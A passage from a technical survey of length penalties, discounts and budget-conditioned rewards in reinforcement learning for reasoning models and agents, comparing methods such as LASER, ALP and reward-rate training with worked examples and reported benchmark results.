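R(y)=C(y)+0.5\cdot\mathbb{1}[y\text{ is correct and }|y|\le L_T]
$$

C(y) is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for an incorrect one and −1 for one in an invalid format. L_T is the target length, which can be 2,048 tokens while the actual cap is 16,384. A correct answer scores 1.5 under the target and 1 over it.

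Under LASER, a setup step that leaves the answer under the target incurs no penalty. A step that pushes the answer over the target loses 0.5 points if the answer is right, and further tokens add no penalty until the cap. To make up for this loss, the step has to raise the success rate by a third, for example from 60% to 80%. If answers were truncated at the target instead, no success rate would be high enough. When lengths are uncertain, an extra token reduces the expected reward at most a quarter as much under LASER as under truncation at the target.

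Liu and colleagues compared the two on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. They averaged results over four mathematics benchmarks, the hardest of which is the 2024 AIME.

| Training rule | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.9% | 10,177 | 28.9% | 15,956 |
| Truncation at 4,096 | 49.4% | 1,646 | 19.2% | 2,481 |
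| Truncation at 8,192 | 55.3% | 2,915 | 24.8% | 4,465 |
| LASER, target 2,048 | 57.1% | 2,895 | 29.2% | 4,815 |
| LASER, target 8,192 | 60.2% | 4,509 | 31.5% | 6,589 |

The fairest comparison is between truncation at 8,192 tokens and LASER with a target of 2,048, because the two models write answers of almost the same average length. LASER is 1.8 points more accurate overall and 4.4 points more accurate on the AIME. Before training, more than 75% of the model's AIME answers ran past 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on the easier MATH500, so truncation removed far more of the reasoning on harder problems.

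The average MATH500 answer also shrank under the 8,192-token limit, from 5,042 tokens to 1,795, although most answers already fitted. A sharp budget should put little direct pressure on a 5,000-token answer, which is well inside that limit. The model may have learned to write shorter answers on problems where the limit mattered, then done the same on the rest. Developers therefore can't assume that behaviour well inside a limit will stay the same.

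#### A target for each level of difficulty

A second version, LASER-D, sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems, which it sorts by how many of the model's attempts succeed. It periodically resets each target to the shortest length at which it expects at least one complete, correct answer per group. For groups of eight, it assumes six correct answers for an easy problem, three for a medium one and one for a hard one. The target therefore needs to fit only a sixth of answers to easy problems, but all answers to hard ones. Extra steps are then penalised most on easy tasks and almost not at all on hard ones, the opposite of what happens with a single limit.

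With targets starting at 4,096 tokens, LASER-D reached 34.2% on the AIME with 5,750 tokens. It was more accurate and used fewer tokens than LASER with a target of 8,192. On a 7-billion-parameter model, LASER-D reached 58.3%, compared with 51.9% for truncation at 8,192 tokens and 53.1% for the original model.

Liu and colleagues also had another language model label the kinds of reasoning in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers. During training with a close variant of LASER-D, backtracking fell from over 30% of the labelled steps to just above 10%, while the share of verification held steady and that of subgoal setting rose slightly. Subgoal setting is the closest thing to planning in a mathematics answer, so this length reward seems to have cut backtracking more than planning.

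#### Whether truncation deserves its reputation

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, dispute that truncation is too blunt. They kept it as the only length penalty and changed the rest of the training recipe, including normalising rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group. They report answers over 70% shorter than before, with higher accuracy than all the earlier methods they compared. This suggests that some of the accuracy lost in truncation experiments is due to the rest of the recipe, and that LASER's advantage over truncation may be smaller when that recipe is better.

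### Penalising answers that are long for their task

A fixed threshold ignores the fact that some tasks need more work than others. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each correct answer with other correct answers to the same problem instead:

$$
R(y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ is correct}]\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{|y|-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)
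$$

The mean and standard deviation describe the lengths of the correct answers to that problem, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The penalty strength α is below 1, so any correct answer scores higher than a wrong one.

At α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns a reward of 0.90. An answer one standard deviation longer earns 0.85, and the reward never falls below 0.80 at any length. If successful attempts at a task average 40 turns with a standard deviation of 15, ten extra turns of setup lower the reward for success from 0.90 to 0.87. The setup must then raise a 60% success rate to about 62% to break even. Thirty extra turns would have to raise it to about 66%, compared with 81% under a discount of γ = 0.99 per turn. The penalty for each extra turn is largest near the average length and shrinks beyond it, whereas under a limit it grows as the attempt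 gets longer.

The penalty for setup starts with the first extra token, but its size depends on how long the other attempts are. If every attempt spent ten turns on setup, the average length would rise by ten turns and a typical success would again earn a reward of 0.90. The pressure to be shorter would continue however short the attempts became, because the shorter successes in each group would still score above the longer ones.

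Arora and Zanette trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for only 100 steps. With the larger model, α = 0.1 cut MATH500 answers from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, with a 1% loss of accuracy. At α = 0.2, AIME answers went from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, with a 2% loss. Compared with training at α = 0, training at α = 0.2 made answers 77% shorter on school-level problems and 22% shorter on the AIME, so the model learned to shorten its answers more on easier problems. At α = 0.4, answers shrank quickly and accuracy dropped further. Answers also got shorter at α = 0, so some of the shortening under LASER's 8,192-token limit may have come from the training itself.

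#### When a small penalty becomes a large one

GRPO divides each weight in the update by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Arora and Zanette left this step out and show what happens with it. Suppose every attempt at an easy problem is right, and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest answer is α/2 above the average, and the standard deviation is α/√12. Dividing one by the other gives

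$$
\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73
$$

The strength α cancels, so a penalty of 0.01 pushes towards short answers as strongly as a penalty of 0.4. In an experiment with this division, length and accuracy fell sharply together.

Later comparisons found that the penalty lowered accuracy on easy problems, where groups of all-correct attempts are common. In the LASER experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a model with the penalty at α = 0.2. It scored 28.1% on the AIME, close to the original model's 28.9%, but its MATH500 score fell from 83.9% to 78.1%. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found a larger gap on MATH500. After 800 training steps, a model trained with the penalty at the same α scored 60.5%, against 87.2% for plain GRPO, while the two models' AIME scores were almost equal.

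DAPO also divides by the standard deviation, but it discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. This prevents the length penalty from determining an update alone. If a developer adds the soft penalty to a GRPO set-up without this filter, some updates may depend only on length.

### How strong the penalty should be

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of three small models, changing only the length-control method and its strength. They included Arora and Zanette's penalty and another called ALP (Adaptive Length Penalty):

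$$
R(y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ is correct}]-\beta\,|y|\,\max\!\left(\text{acc},\tfrac1G\right)
$$

Here acc is the model's current success rate on the problem and G is the number of attempts in the group, 16 in these runs. Each token lowers the reward, whether the answer is right or wrong, but by less on problems that the model rarely solves. At β = 0.0001, one of the strengths used, a 1,000-token plan lowers the reward by 0.05 when the success rate is 50% and by 0.006 when it is one in 16. Both are 10% of the expected reward, so for short additions ALP behaves much like a discount of 0.9999 per token.

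Accuracy usually peaked at an intermediate length. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens under ALP, compared with 19.5% with answers of over 12,000 tokens without a length penalty. The pattern also appeared in code writing, and it persisted when every run had the same computing time or when the test limit was 64K tokens instead of 32K.

They explain the peak by comparing single answers with the most common answer among many samples. As answers got longer, the most common answer was right more often, but single answers also differed from it more often. Beyond some length, the second effect outweighed the first. If that carries over to agents, longer attempts would improve the typical outcome while making any one run less reliable.

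The result doesn't justify a strong penalty everywhere. Qwen3-1.7B did as well or slightly better with no penalty on most of the benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models, from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. A penalty tuned on easier problems does harm on the tasks where longer responses help most. Nohara and colleagues also note that the best penalty strength varied with the model and the method, so a developer has to search for it again in each new set-up.

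### When a penalty rewards giving up

Li and colleagues group length rewards into those that add a length term to the task reward and those that multiply the two. If an added term also applies to wrong answers, the model can raise its score by writing less, whether or not it solves the problem.

Kimi k1.5, an earlier model from the developers of Kimi K2, was trained with a term of this kind. The term adds 0.5 to the reward of the shortest right answer in a group and subtracts 0.5 from that of the longest. Wrong answers get no bonus but can lose up to 0.5. When every attempt at a problem fails, the shortest therefore scores 0 and the longest −0.5, which trains the model to fail sooner. This penalises preparation on the problems that the model can't yet solve. When Li and colleagues tried the method, training collapsed, and they blame the added term.

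The simplest remedy is to apply the length penalty only to correct answers, as Arora and Zanette do. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that earlier experiments found this more stable, though why it resists collapse was still an open question. However, *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) observes that naively combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers accuracy, even when the penalty applies only to correct answers.

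Multiplying extends the same idea to rewards that aren't simply 0 or 1. Li and colleagues use

$$
R'(y)=R(y)\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,|y|/\bar\ell}
$$

where ℓ̄ is the average length in the group. A failed attempt scores zero at any length, so brevity alone earns nothing. After 800 steps, this method reached 44.0% on the 2024 AIME with 8,760 tokens per answer. Plain GRPO reached 41.0% with 12,885, and truncation at 8K reached 34.8% with 6,684.

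*CARE-PO* (2026) does the same for an agent's tool calls, multiplying the value of the result by an efficiency factor. The factor depends on the ratio of calls made to the estimated number the task needs, so twenty calls lower the score less on a task that needs fifteen than on one that needs five. Any attempt that delivers a result scores above any that doesn't, and *CARE-PO* points out that a deduction per step can't guarantee this.

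According to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), a strong penalty on tool calls early in training can make a model avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help. The model is especially likely to avoid setup steps, because it has to try them many times before their benefit shows up in the success rate.

Some added length penalties do work. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) deducted half a point for a full-length answer and proportionally less for shorter ones. This made answers shorter and more accurate on a task that asks for a yes-or-no judgement about a story. The paper suggests that such a penalty may be harder to balance in long-form writing.

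### Rewards that rise with length

Some developers have rewarded length instead, hoping for more thorough reasoning. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, reproduced a reward that adds |y|/L_max to the correctness score. Answers quickly grew longer, and by training step 54 the limit was cutting off 52.9% of them. Accuracy suffered badly because the truncated answers were often incomplete.

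This reward is likely to encourage padding. Suppose a model has used half the allowed length and is ready to answer, with probability p of being right. Answering now earns 0.5 + p on average, while filling the remaining space with any text earns 1. The model does better by running on whenever p is below one half, so it tends towards the limit on hard problems. Setup steps earn some reward instead of a penalty, but so does repeating the same sentence.

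Xin and colleagues' own reward rises with length up to a turning point and then falls. With x = |y|/L_max and a turning point at half the limit, the length term is

$$
R_l=\begin{cases}1-(1-2x)^2 & x\le 0.5\\ 1-2(2x-1)^2 & x>0.5\end{cases}
$$

The length reward is 0.75 when a response uses a quarter of the token limit, peaks at 1 when it uses half, and falls to −1 at the limit. It was combined with a reward for correct formatting, and the model got no feedback on whether its answers were right. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.0% for one trained on correctness. The limit was only 3,072 tokens. Placing the peak anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 of the limit gave similar results, but at 1.0 answers ran into the limit again, and at 0.1 they became so short that accuracy fell.

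Under this reward, an early setup step raises the score of a short answer and lowers the score of a long one. The reward also sets the same ideal length for every problem, a strong assumption for tasks as varied as an agent's.

### How a cost on length differs from a discount

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, applied an actual discount factor to language models. They multiply the correctness reward by γ for every reasoning token, and leave the tokens of the final answer undiscounted. When γ is close to 1, the expected reward is approximately

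$$
J_\gamma\approx p\,\bigl[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr]
$$

where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of the successful attempts. The success rate dominates, and length decides between strategies that succeed equally often. They prove that for any finite set of strategies, some γ below 1 is close enough to 1 that the best strategy under discounting is also the most accurate, and the shortest among the most accurate.

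How close γ must be to 1 depends on the alternatives. Suppose one strategy always succeeds in four steps and another succeeds 90% of the time in two. The first has the higher discounted return only if γ² is above 0.9, or γ above about 0.95. If 1,000 tokens of preparation raise success from 50% to 51%, γ must be above 0.99998 per token for the preparation to be worthwhile. The proof guarantees that a safe value exists, but to choose one a developer would have to know the smallest improvement worth keeping. In experiments, Ayoub and colleagues shortened answers substantially on several mathematics benchmarks while matching the accuracy of undiscounted training.

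When the only reward comes at the end, the discount γ^L depends only on total length, as DAPO's penalty does. An extra turn lowers γ^L equally whether the model uses it to read at the start or to check at the end. Discounting differs from a plain length penalty in other ways.

A discount removes a fraction of the expected reward, whereas a flat penalty subtracts a fixed amount. Ten extra turns at γ = 0.99 reduce the expected reward by about 10%, so on a task with a 5% success rate, using those turns for preparation would be nearly worthwhile if it raised the rate to 5.5%. A flat penalty of 0.01 per turn would subtract 0.1, so preparation would have to raise the rate to 15%. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting. This is true when choosing between equally successful strategies, but not when success is rare, because the flat penalty also applies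 to failed attempts.

A discount also depends on when rewards arrive within an attempt, so it can penalise slow preparation even when the attempt gets no longer. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 when the first of two features works and 0.5 when the second does, and the attempt lasts 80 turns either way. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, preparation that delays the first feature from turn 20 to turn 60 lowers the discounted value of that reward from 0.41 to 0.27. A penalty on total length stays the same.

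Training software that discounts usually weights an action at turn t by γ^(L−t), the discount from that turn to the end. In a successful 80-turn attempt at γ = 0.99, an action at turn 2 gets a weight of 0.46 and one at turn 75 gets 0.95, so early setup steps receive less than half the reinforcement of late ones. A length penalty instead lowers the score of the whole attempt, and that score applies equally to every token. Ayoub and colleagues also use one score for the whole answer, so their discount doesn't favour late tokens.

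The table compares the different forms for a 1,000-token plan at the start of an answer. It gives the success rate at which adding the plan breaks even, assuming that without it the answer would succeed half the time and have one of three known lengths. Correct answers average 8,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,000, and the cap is 20,480 tokens except in the first row.

| Form of the cost | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 17,000 tokens |
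|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation at 8,192 | 50% | never | no reward either way |
| DAPO's soft penalty | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| LASER, target 8,192 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, α = 0.2 | 50.6% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| Deduction of 0.5 for a full-length answer | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Discount of 0.99 per 1,000 tokens | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

Under the first three forms, the plan's penalty depends almost entirely on where the answer ends relative to a threshold. The other forms always penalise the plan, but lightly enough that a modest improvement outweighs the penalty.

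### Paying for clock time

Token counts miss the cost of slow tools, since a command that trains a model for an hour may take only 50 tokens to write. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, charge for the time directly. Each action earns

$$
\tilde r = r-\hat\rho\,\delta
$$

where r is the ordinary reward, δ is the time the action takes and ρ̂ is an estimate of how much reward the agent could earn per unit of time. The charge is an opportunity cost. Maximising it, with a good estimate of ρ̂, maximises long-run reward per second.

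Suppose one script for training a classifier scores 0.80 in 100 seconds and another scores 0.85 in 150. With a penalty of ρ̂ = 0.0005 per second, the slower script is better, at 0.775 against 0.75. At ρ̂ = 0.002 it is worse, at 0.55 against 0.60. The two are equal at ρ̂ = 0.001. The penalty per second is the same throughout an episode, but it rises over training as the agent gets better at earning reward quickly. Thirty seconds of setup that were worthwhile at the start of training may therefore not be worthwhile later.

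The agent in the experiments was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. It wrote complete scripts for 22 tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark built from data-science competitions, and then revised them. Since δ measured how long each script ran, it included the time spent processing data and trying several models, but not the time spent planning before writing the code.

A script that crashes on its first line earns no reward but takes almost no time, so the formula would rank it above many genuine attempts. Tian and Yang therefore counted each failed script as having used the full time limit and added a penalty of 10.

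Within the same time budget, the method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 19.2% on average, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. In one task, the ordinary agent trained boosted decision trees on two kinds of features for 13 seconds and got a prediction error (log loss) of 0.727. The time-charged agent used a simpler model on one kind and got 0.469 in 5 seconds. On NanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model to a target error as fast as possible, the time-charged agent beat the target error by a margin 85.7% larger than the ordinary agent's.

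These comparisons fix the total time, and an agent that writes faster scripts fits more revisions into it. They don't show which agent would write the better script given plenty of time. Reward per second also assumes that rewards from repeated tries add up. A script that scores 0.4 in 40 seconds earns reward faster than one that scores 0.8 in 100 seconds, but two mediocre models don't help a user who needs one good one. For a single long task with one final score, the formula can undervalue slow preparation unless the developer sets ρ̂ from the real cost of waiting.

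## Training one model for many budgets

All the rules so far fix the limits and penalties before training starts. But a user may need an answer within ten turns one day and accept forty on another, and a model trained under a single limit learns only one pace. Developers can instead vary the budget between attempts and tell the model the total and the amount remaining, so that it learns to prepare only when the budget allows.

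### How the training works

Lamb and colleagues trained agents this way and compared ten rewards. They started from the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, a family of open models, and used two environments. In AppWorld, the agent runs errands in simulated phone apps by writing Python code that calls the apps' functions. In BabyAI, it moves around a grid described in text, opening doors and picking up objects. An AppWorld budget limits either steps (turns), calls to the apps' functions, or generated tokens, and a BabyAI budget limits turns. They trained a separate model for each combination of environment and budget type.

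To choose the budgets, they first trained a model with a reward that ignored the budget, then measured how much each of its attempts used. They set six budgets at the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of that distribution. For the larger model in AppWorld, this gave 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 steps. The training software drew each budget equally often and let most attempts run past it, up to 40 turns.

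The update compares the undiscounted rewards of eight attempts at the same task with the same budget. If a group mixed budgets, part of the difference in reward between attempts would come from the budget rather than the agent's actions, which would add noise.

Even with a budget of 36 steps, more than any used in training, the larger untrained model completed only 37% of AppWorld tasks in time, and the smaller one only 19%.

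### Ten rewards for the same budget

Let R be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let c be the amount used divided by the budget, so c = 1.1 means 10% over budget. Let e be the overspend, which is c − 1 for an attempt over budget and 0 otherwise. The table lists the rewards from best to worst.

The third column considers an agent with a budget of 20 steps that succeeds half the time in 18 steps. It shows the success rate that would justify four steps of setup, which would take the agent to 22. The last column measures how well each reward worked. For each budget, Lamb and colleagues subtracted the share of tasks that a model completed within the budget from the best share that any of the ten rewards achieved. They averaged these gaps over eight experiments, four with each model size.

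| Reward | Score | Success rate needed for the setup | Average gap to the best (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned price plus ramp | R, minus Λ + e/2 if over budget | 85% | 2.92 |
| Zero above the budget | R within budget, 0 over it | never | 3.33 |
| Linear cost from the first step | R − c/2 | 60% | 3.75 |
| Smooth penalty above the budget | R + 1 − 2σ(2e) | 60% | 3.82 |
| Smooth penalty throughout | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 60% | 4.31 |
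| Exponential decay above the budget | R × exp(−2e) | 61% | 4.32 |
| −1 above the budget | R within budget, −1 over it | never | 6.00 |
| Learned price | R, minus Λ if over budget | 80% | 7.46 |
| Stopping at the budget | R, and the attempt ends at the budget | never | 7.56 |
| Ramp in the style of DAPO | R − e/2 | 55% | 14.01 |

The deductions c/2 and e/2 stop growing once an attempt has used twice its budget. Here σ is the sigmoid, and Λ is a penalty coefficient that changes during training; the example sets it to 0.3.

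Eight of the ten rewards do not penalize time until the budget runs out. If the same setup lengthened an attempt from 12 steps to 16, any gain in the success rate would justify the extra steps under those eight rewards. The linear cost would still require a success rate of 60%, and the smooth penalty that applies throughout would require about 59%.

Every formula is based on the share of the budget used, so the penalty for a step depends on the budget in the prompt. Under the linear cost, one step lowers the reward by 0.05 when the budget is 10 steps and by 0.017 when it is 29. To make up for the penalty, three steps of setup would therefore have to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points with a 10-step budget and by about 5 with a 29-step budget.

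#### How the learned price works

A developer who picks a fixed penalty has to guess how large it must be to keep overruns rare, and the right size probably differs between a budget of 10 steps and one of 29. The learned price removes the guess by tracking overruns separately at each budget b:

$$
\Lambda_b \leftarrow \min\Bigl\{\Lambda_{\max},\ \max\bigl\{0,\ \Lambda_b+\eta\,(\hat p_b-0.05)\bigr\}\Bigr\}
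$$

p̂ is the share of attempts at budget b in the latest batch that ran over. The price rises when more than 5% overrun and falls when fewer do. For the larger model η was 0.06, so if 40% of attempts overran, the price rose by 0.021 at each update that included that budget. The price would need about 24 such updates, out of 120 in the run, to climb from 0 to 0.5.

The ceiling Λ_max is 1 for the price alone and 0.5 when the ramp is added, since the ramp can subtract another 0.5. With these ceilings, a success over budget never scores below a failure within it. But the price can stay at its ceiling while overruns remain above 5%, so the method doesn't guarantee the target.

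### What the ranking suggests

The ramp did worst by a wide margin, probably because its penalty for running over budget is small. A success that runs 20% over budget still earns 0.9, so running that far over is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of success by more than 10 points. But the test counts only successes within the budget, so the reward trained the model to accept overruns that the test scored as failures.

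This is weak evidence about DAPO's own formula, because DAPO puts its ramp just below a hard cap, whereas Lamb and colleagues started theirs at the budget and ended it at twice the budget. A ramp that ended at the budget would have penalized the last few steps within the budget.

Penalising time inside the budget didn't help either. The linear cost and the smooth penalty throughout were competitive, but giving zero reward above the budget did slightly better and is simpler. A developer who only wants tasks finished within a limit doesn't seem to need to penalise early preparation.

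Like other length penalties that apply to failures, the linear penalty can reward giving up. An agent that expects to use its whole budget loses 0.5, while one that quits on the first step loses almost nothing, so quitting is better on any task with less than an even chance of success. Since the linear penalty came third, the agents probably didn't learn to quit on a large scale, possibly because the update can reinforce quitting only if some attempts in a group already quit.

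Agents trained with the −1 rule stayed within budget most reliably, but they solved fewer tasks. The earlier formula for an extra penalty shows how much more this rule penalizes a setup step that pushes some attempts over the budget. If half the finished attempts succeed, the step reduces expected reward three times as much as it would under a rule that gives zero above the budget. If a tenth succeed, it reduces expected reward eleven times as much. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the agents became hesitant near the limit. The −1 rule still makes sense where an overrun does real harm and nothing will cut the agent off.

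Training made the agents adjust their usage to step and token budgets. They generally used more when the prompt allowed more, and more on hard tasks. With call budgets, usage followed the difficulty of the task and hardly changed with the allowance. The trained agents also got more done in each step by batching calls. Under a step budget, their advantage carried over to harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and to ASTRA, a separate benchmark of assistant tasks such as email and calendars, where budgets ranged from 2 to 14 steps.

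### Why overrunning beat stopping

Giving zero reward to attempts that exceed the budget sets the same objective as stopping attempts at the budget, because in both cases an attempt earns 1 if it succeeds within the budget and 0 otherwise. But stopping attempts did worse, by about four points on average.

The difference is in how much of the attempt the update covers. Suppose the budget is 10 steps, an agent needs 25, and another attempt in the group succeeds. If the software stops the agent at step 10, the update makes those 10 steps less likely. If the software lets the agent finish and scores the attempt zero, the update makes all 25 steps less likely, including the 15 taken after the prompt showed that no budget remained. Lamb and colleagues credit this extra signal for the better result.

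The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Nothing the agent does after the limit can affect whether it succeeds before the limit, so the gain has to come indirectly. An agent that rereads documentation at step 18 probably does so at step 8 too, and an update that discourages rereading at step 18 may also discourage it at step 8. No experiment separates this effect from other causes.

Letting attempts overrun also uses more computing power. With a budget of 10 steps and a ceiling of 40, an attempt can take four times as long to generate as one that stops at the budget. A developer with little computing power might still prefer to stop attempts at the budget and accept somewhat weaker results.

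### When a penalty cancels out

The update subtracts the group's average reward, so a penalty that every attempt in the group receives has no effect. In the notation used so far, the weight on attempt i under the learned price plus ramp is

$$
A_i=(R_i-\bar R)-(P_i-\bar P)-\Lambda_b\,(u_i-\hat p)
$$

where P is the ramp deduction, u is 1 if the attempt overran and 0 if it didn't, p̂ is here the share of the group that overran, and bars mark group averages. If all eight attempts overran, u and p̂ are both 1 and the last term is zero, however high the price. If all eight also failed, the first term is zero as well.

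The ramp still provides a training signal when every attempt fails and exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 steps and eight failed attempts took 12, 12, 14, 14, 16, 16, 20 and 20 steps. Their ramp deductions run from 0.1 to 0.5 and average 0.275. Relative to that average, the 12-step attempts get a weight of +0.175 and the 20-step ones −0.225, so the model at least learns to fail in fewer steps, which brings it closer to the budget. The learned price alone, zero reward above the budget, and the −1 rule would each give all eight attempts a weight of zero.

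Groups in which all eight attempts overrun are common at tight budgets. The smallest budget is the 1st percentile of what an agent without budget pressure uses. If attempts were independent, all eight would overrun in about 92% of groups at that budget, 43% at the 10th percentile and less than 1% at the median. The model will therefore probably learn little from most early groups at very tight budgets unless the reward also depends on the size of the overrun.

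Cancelling can't account for the whole ranking, though. Zero above the budget has the same blind spot and came second.

### How far to trust the numbers

Most of the comparisons rest on one training run per reward. Lamb and colleagues repeated the larger model's step-budget experiment with two more random seeds for two of the rewards. The three runs with the ramp differed by about ten points at middling budgets, while those with the smooth penalty above the budget differed by a few points. The smooth penalty generally stayed ahead at tight and middling budgets, so the ramp probably does perform worse there. The top four rewards are within a point of each other, so their order could easily change with another seed.

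The evidence also covers only one family of models, at two small sizes, in simulated environments. The trained agents still sometimes exceeded their budgets, so a strict limit in real use needs a cutoff as well. Besides the budget numbers, the prompt included advice on how to save each kind of budget, for example by combining calls that don't depend on each other. Lamb and colleagues didn't train without that advice or without the running count, so we can't tell from their results how much each one contributed.

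### Stating only the total

A running count needs software that tracks the budget and adds a line to every reply. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can do without the count in *One Policy, Any Budget*. Their agents answer factual questions using a search engine, with a budget of 1 to 5 searches.

Training has two phases. In the first, the prompt shows the searches used and remaining at every turn and asks the agent to consider whether it already knows enough to answer. The budget falls from 5 to 1 over this phase, so the agent learns to search before it learns to use fewer searches. In the second phase, the agent sees only the total budget, at the start, and the software favours budgets at which the agent's accuracy is furthest below its best accuracy at any budget. If accuracy were 30%, 34%, 37%, 39% and 40% for budgets of 1 to 5, the gaps would be 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 points,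 and half of the favoured draws would go to a budget of 1. Fewer searches usually mean lower accuracy, so this rule tends to concentrate training on tight budgets. A minimum share for every budget ensures that the agent still trains on loose ones.

The reward includes a bonus for correct answers that leave searches unspent:

$$
\text{bonus}=w\cdot\frac{B-n}{B}\cdot\left(1-\frac{n-n_{\min}}{n_{\max}-n_{\min}}\right)
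$$

Here B is the budget, n is the number of searches used, and n_min and n_max are the fewest and most searches used among the correct answers in the group. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The weight w is proportional to the share of the group that answered correctly. If the budget is 5 and the correct answers used between 1 and 4 searches, the bonus before weighting is 0.80 for one search, 0.40 for two, 0.13 for three and 0 for four.

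This imposes a steep, graded penalty within a hard budget. An exploratory search that only helps the agent phrase a better second one halves the bonus, even though the budget allows both. The weight w softens this penalty on hard questions. If one attempt in eight is right, the bonus counts for an eighth as much as when all eight are right.

With a budget of 5 searches, the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.1% over seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the strongest baseline. On Bamboogle, one of these benchmarks, accuracy rose from about 40% at 5 searches to about 42% at 8, although training never allowed more than 5. Removing the bonus made a smaller model more wasteful and less accurate on a benchmark of multi-step questions (34.8% against 37.5%). The baselines were trained without varying budgets and received the limit only in the prompt, so the lead may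 come from any part of the method.

These results suggest that a model can keep count of its own searches, which are all in its context. But counting to five is easy. A coding agent with a budget of 30,000 tokens can't count them reliably as it writes, so it would probably still need the running total.

### Whether agents know how much they need

An agent with a known budget must also judge how much work remains. If it underestimates the rest of the task, it will begin preparations that leave too little of the budget to finish.

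Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, measured this in five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They recorded attempts without a budget constraint, then replayed each attempt up to every turn and asked the same model for a lower and an upper bound on what it would still use, or a statement that it couldn't finish. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering questions with search, fixing software bugs from SWE-bench, and managing a simulated warehouse.

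In all twenty pairings of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. How well a model did a task was only weakly correlated with how well it estimated the task's cost (about 0.35). On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 fixed the most bugs, 71.9%, but its estimated range contained the true remaining cost 30.3% of the time, compared with 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant, which fixed 57.8%.

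In the earlier example, the limit is 100 turns and tasks take 60 turns on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If the agent spends 30 turns on setup, 70 remain for the task, and 75% of successes still fit. An agent that plans from its own estimate, and believes the average is 45 turns, would expect 95% to fit, so it would underestimate how much setup lowers its chance of finishing in time. Training can correct the resulting behaviour without correcting the estimate, because the update depends on rewards and not on the agent's beliefs.

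In attempts that eventually failed, the models still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and rated it as infeasible only in the last fifth. When Lin and colleagues ended attempts as soon as the model rated the task as impossible, they saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failures, but the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

Most of the rewards that Lamb and colleagues tested give an agent no reason to stop early on a hopeless task. When the reward is zero above the budget, for example, a failure scores 0 whether it comes at step 5 or step 29. Under the linear cost, using the second half of the budget lowers the reward by 0.25, so an agent at the halfway point should stop if its chance of success is below 25%. A graded penalty therefore discourages spending more time on hopeless attempts, but it also discourages long shots that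 would have succeeded.

Lin and colleagues tried to train the skill directly in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Imitating good examples raised its accuracy at predicting whether it could finish from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after reinforcement learning, only 47% of the cost ranges it predicted contained the true figure. Training collapsed when they used reinforcement learning without the examples.

### Effort settings

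Many developers let users choose an effort level, such as "low" or "max", instead of a numeric budget. The level sets how heavily the model should weigh time against the quality of its answer, and the developer has to train one model to work at several levels.

#### Separate experts for each level

Moonshot AI trained its 2026 model, Kimi K3, with reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks and multiple effort levels (*Kimi K3*, 2026). According to Diogenes's study notes on that technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, the developers trained nine experts, each for one domain and one effort level, and then combined them. Nine would fit three domains and the three effort levels in the launch announcement (Kimi, 2026), which lists maximum effort as the default, with low and high modes to follow.

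Lamb and colleagues describe the rewards for these experts as step functions, and they based their −1 rule on those rewards. Under a rule of that kind, using more time within each level's budget doesn't lower the reward, but an overrun scores worse than a failure. A setup step that fits easily within the budget at high effort could cause an overrun at low effort.

On-policy distillation then combines the experts into one model. The combined model writes an answer at some effort level, and training moves its probability for each token closer to that of the expert for that level. This gives a training signal at every token instead of one score per attempt.

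#### Why not train all the levels together?

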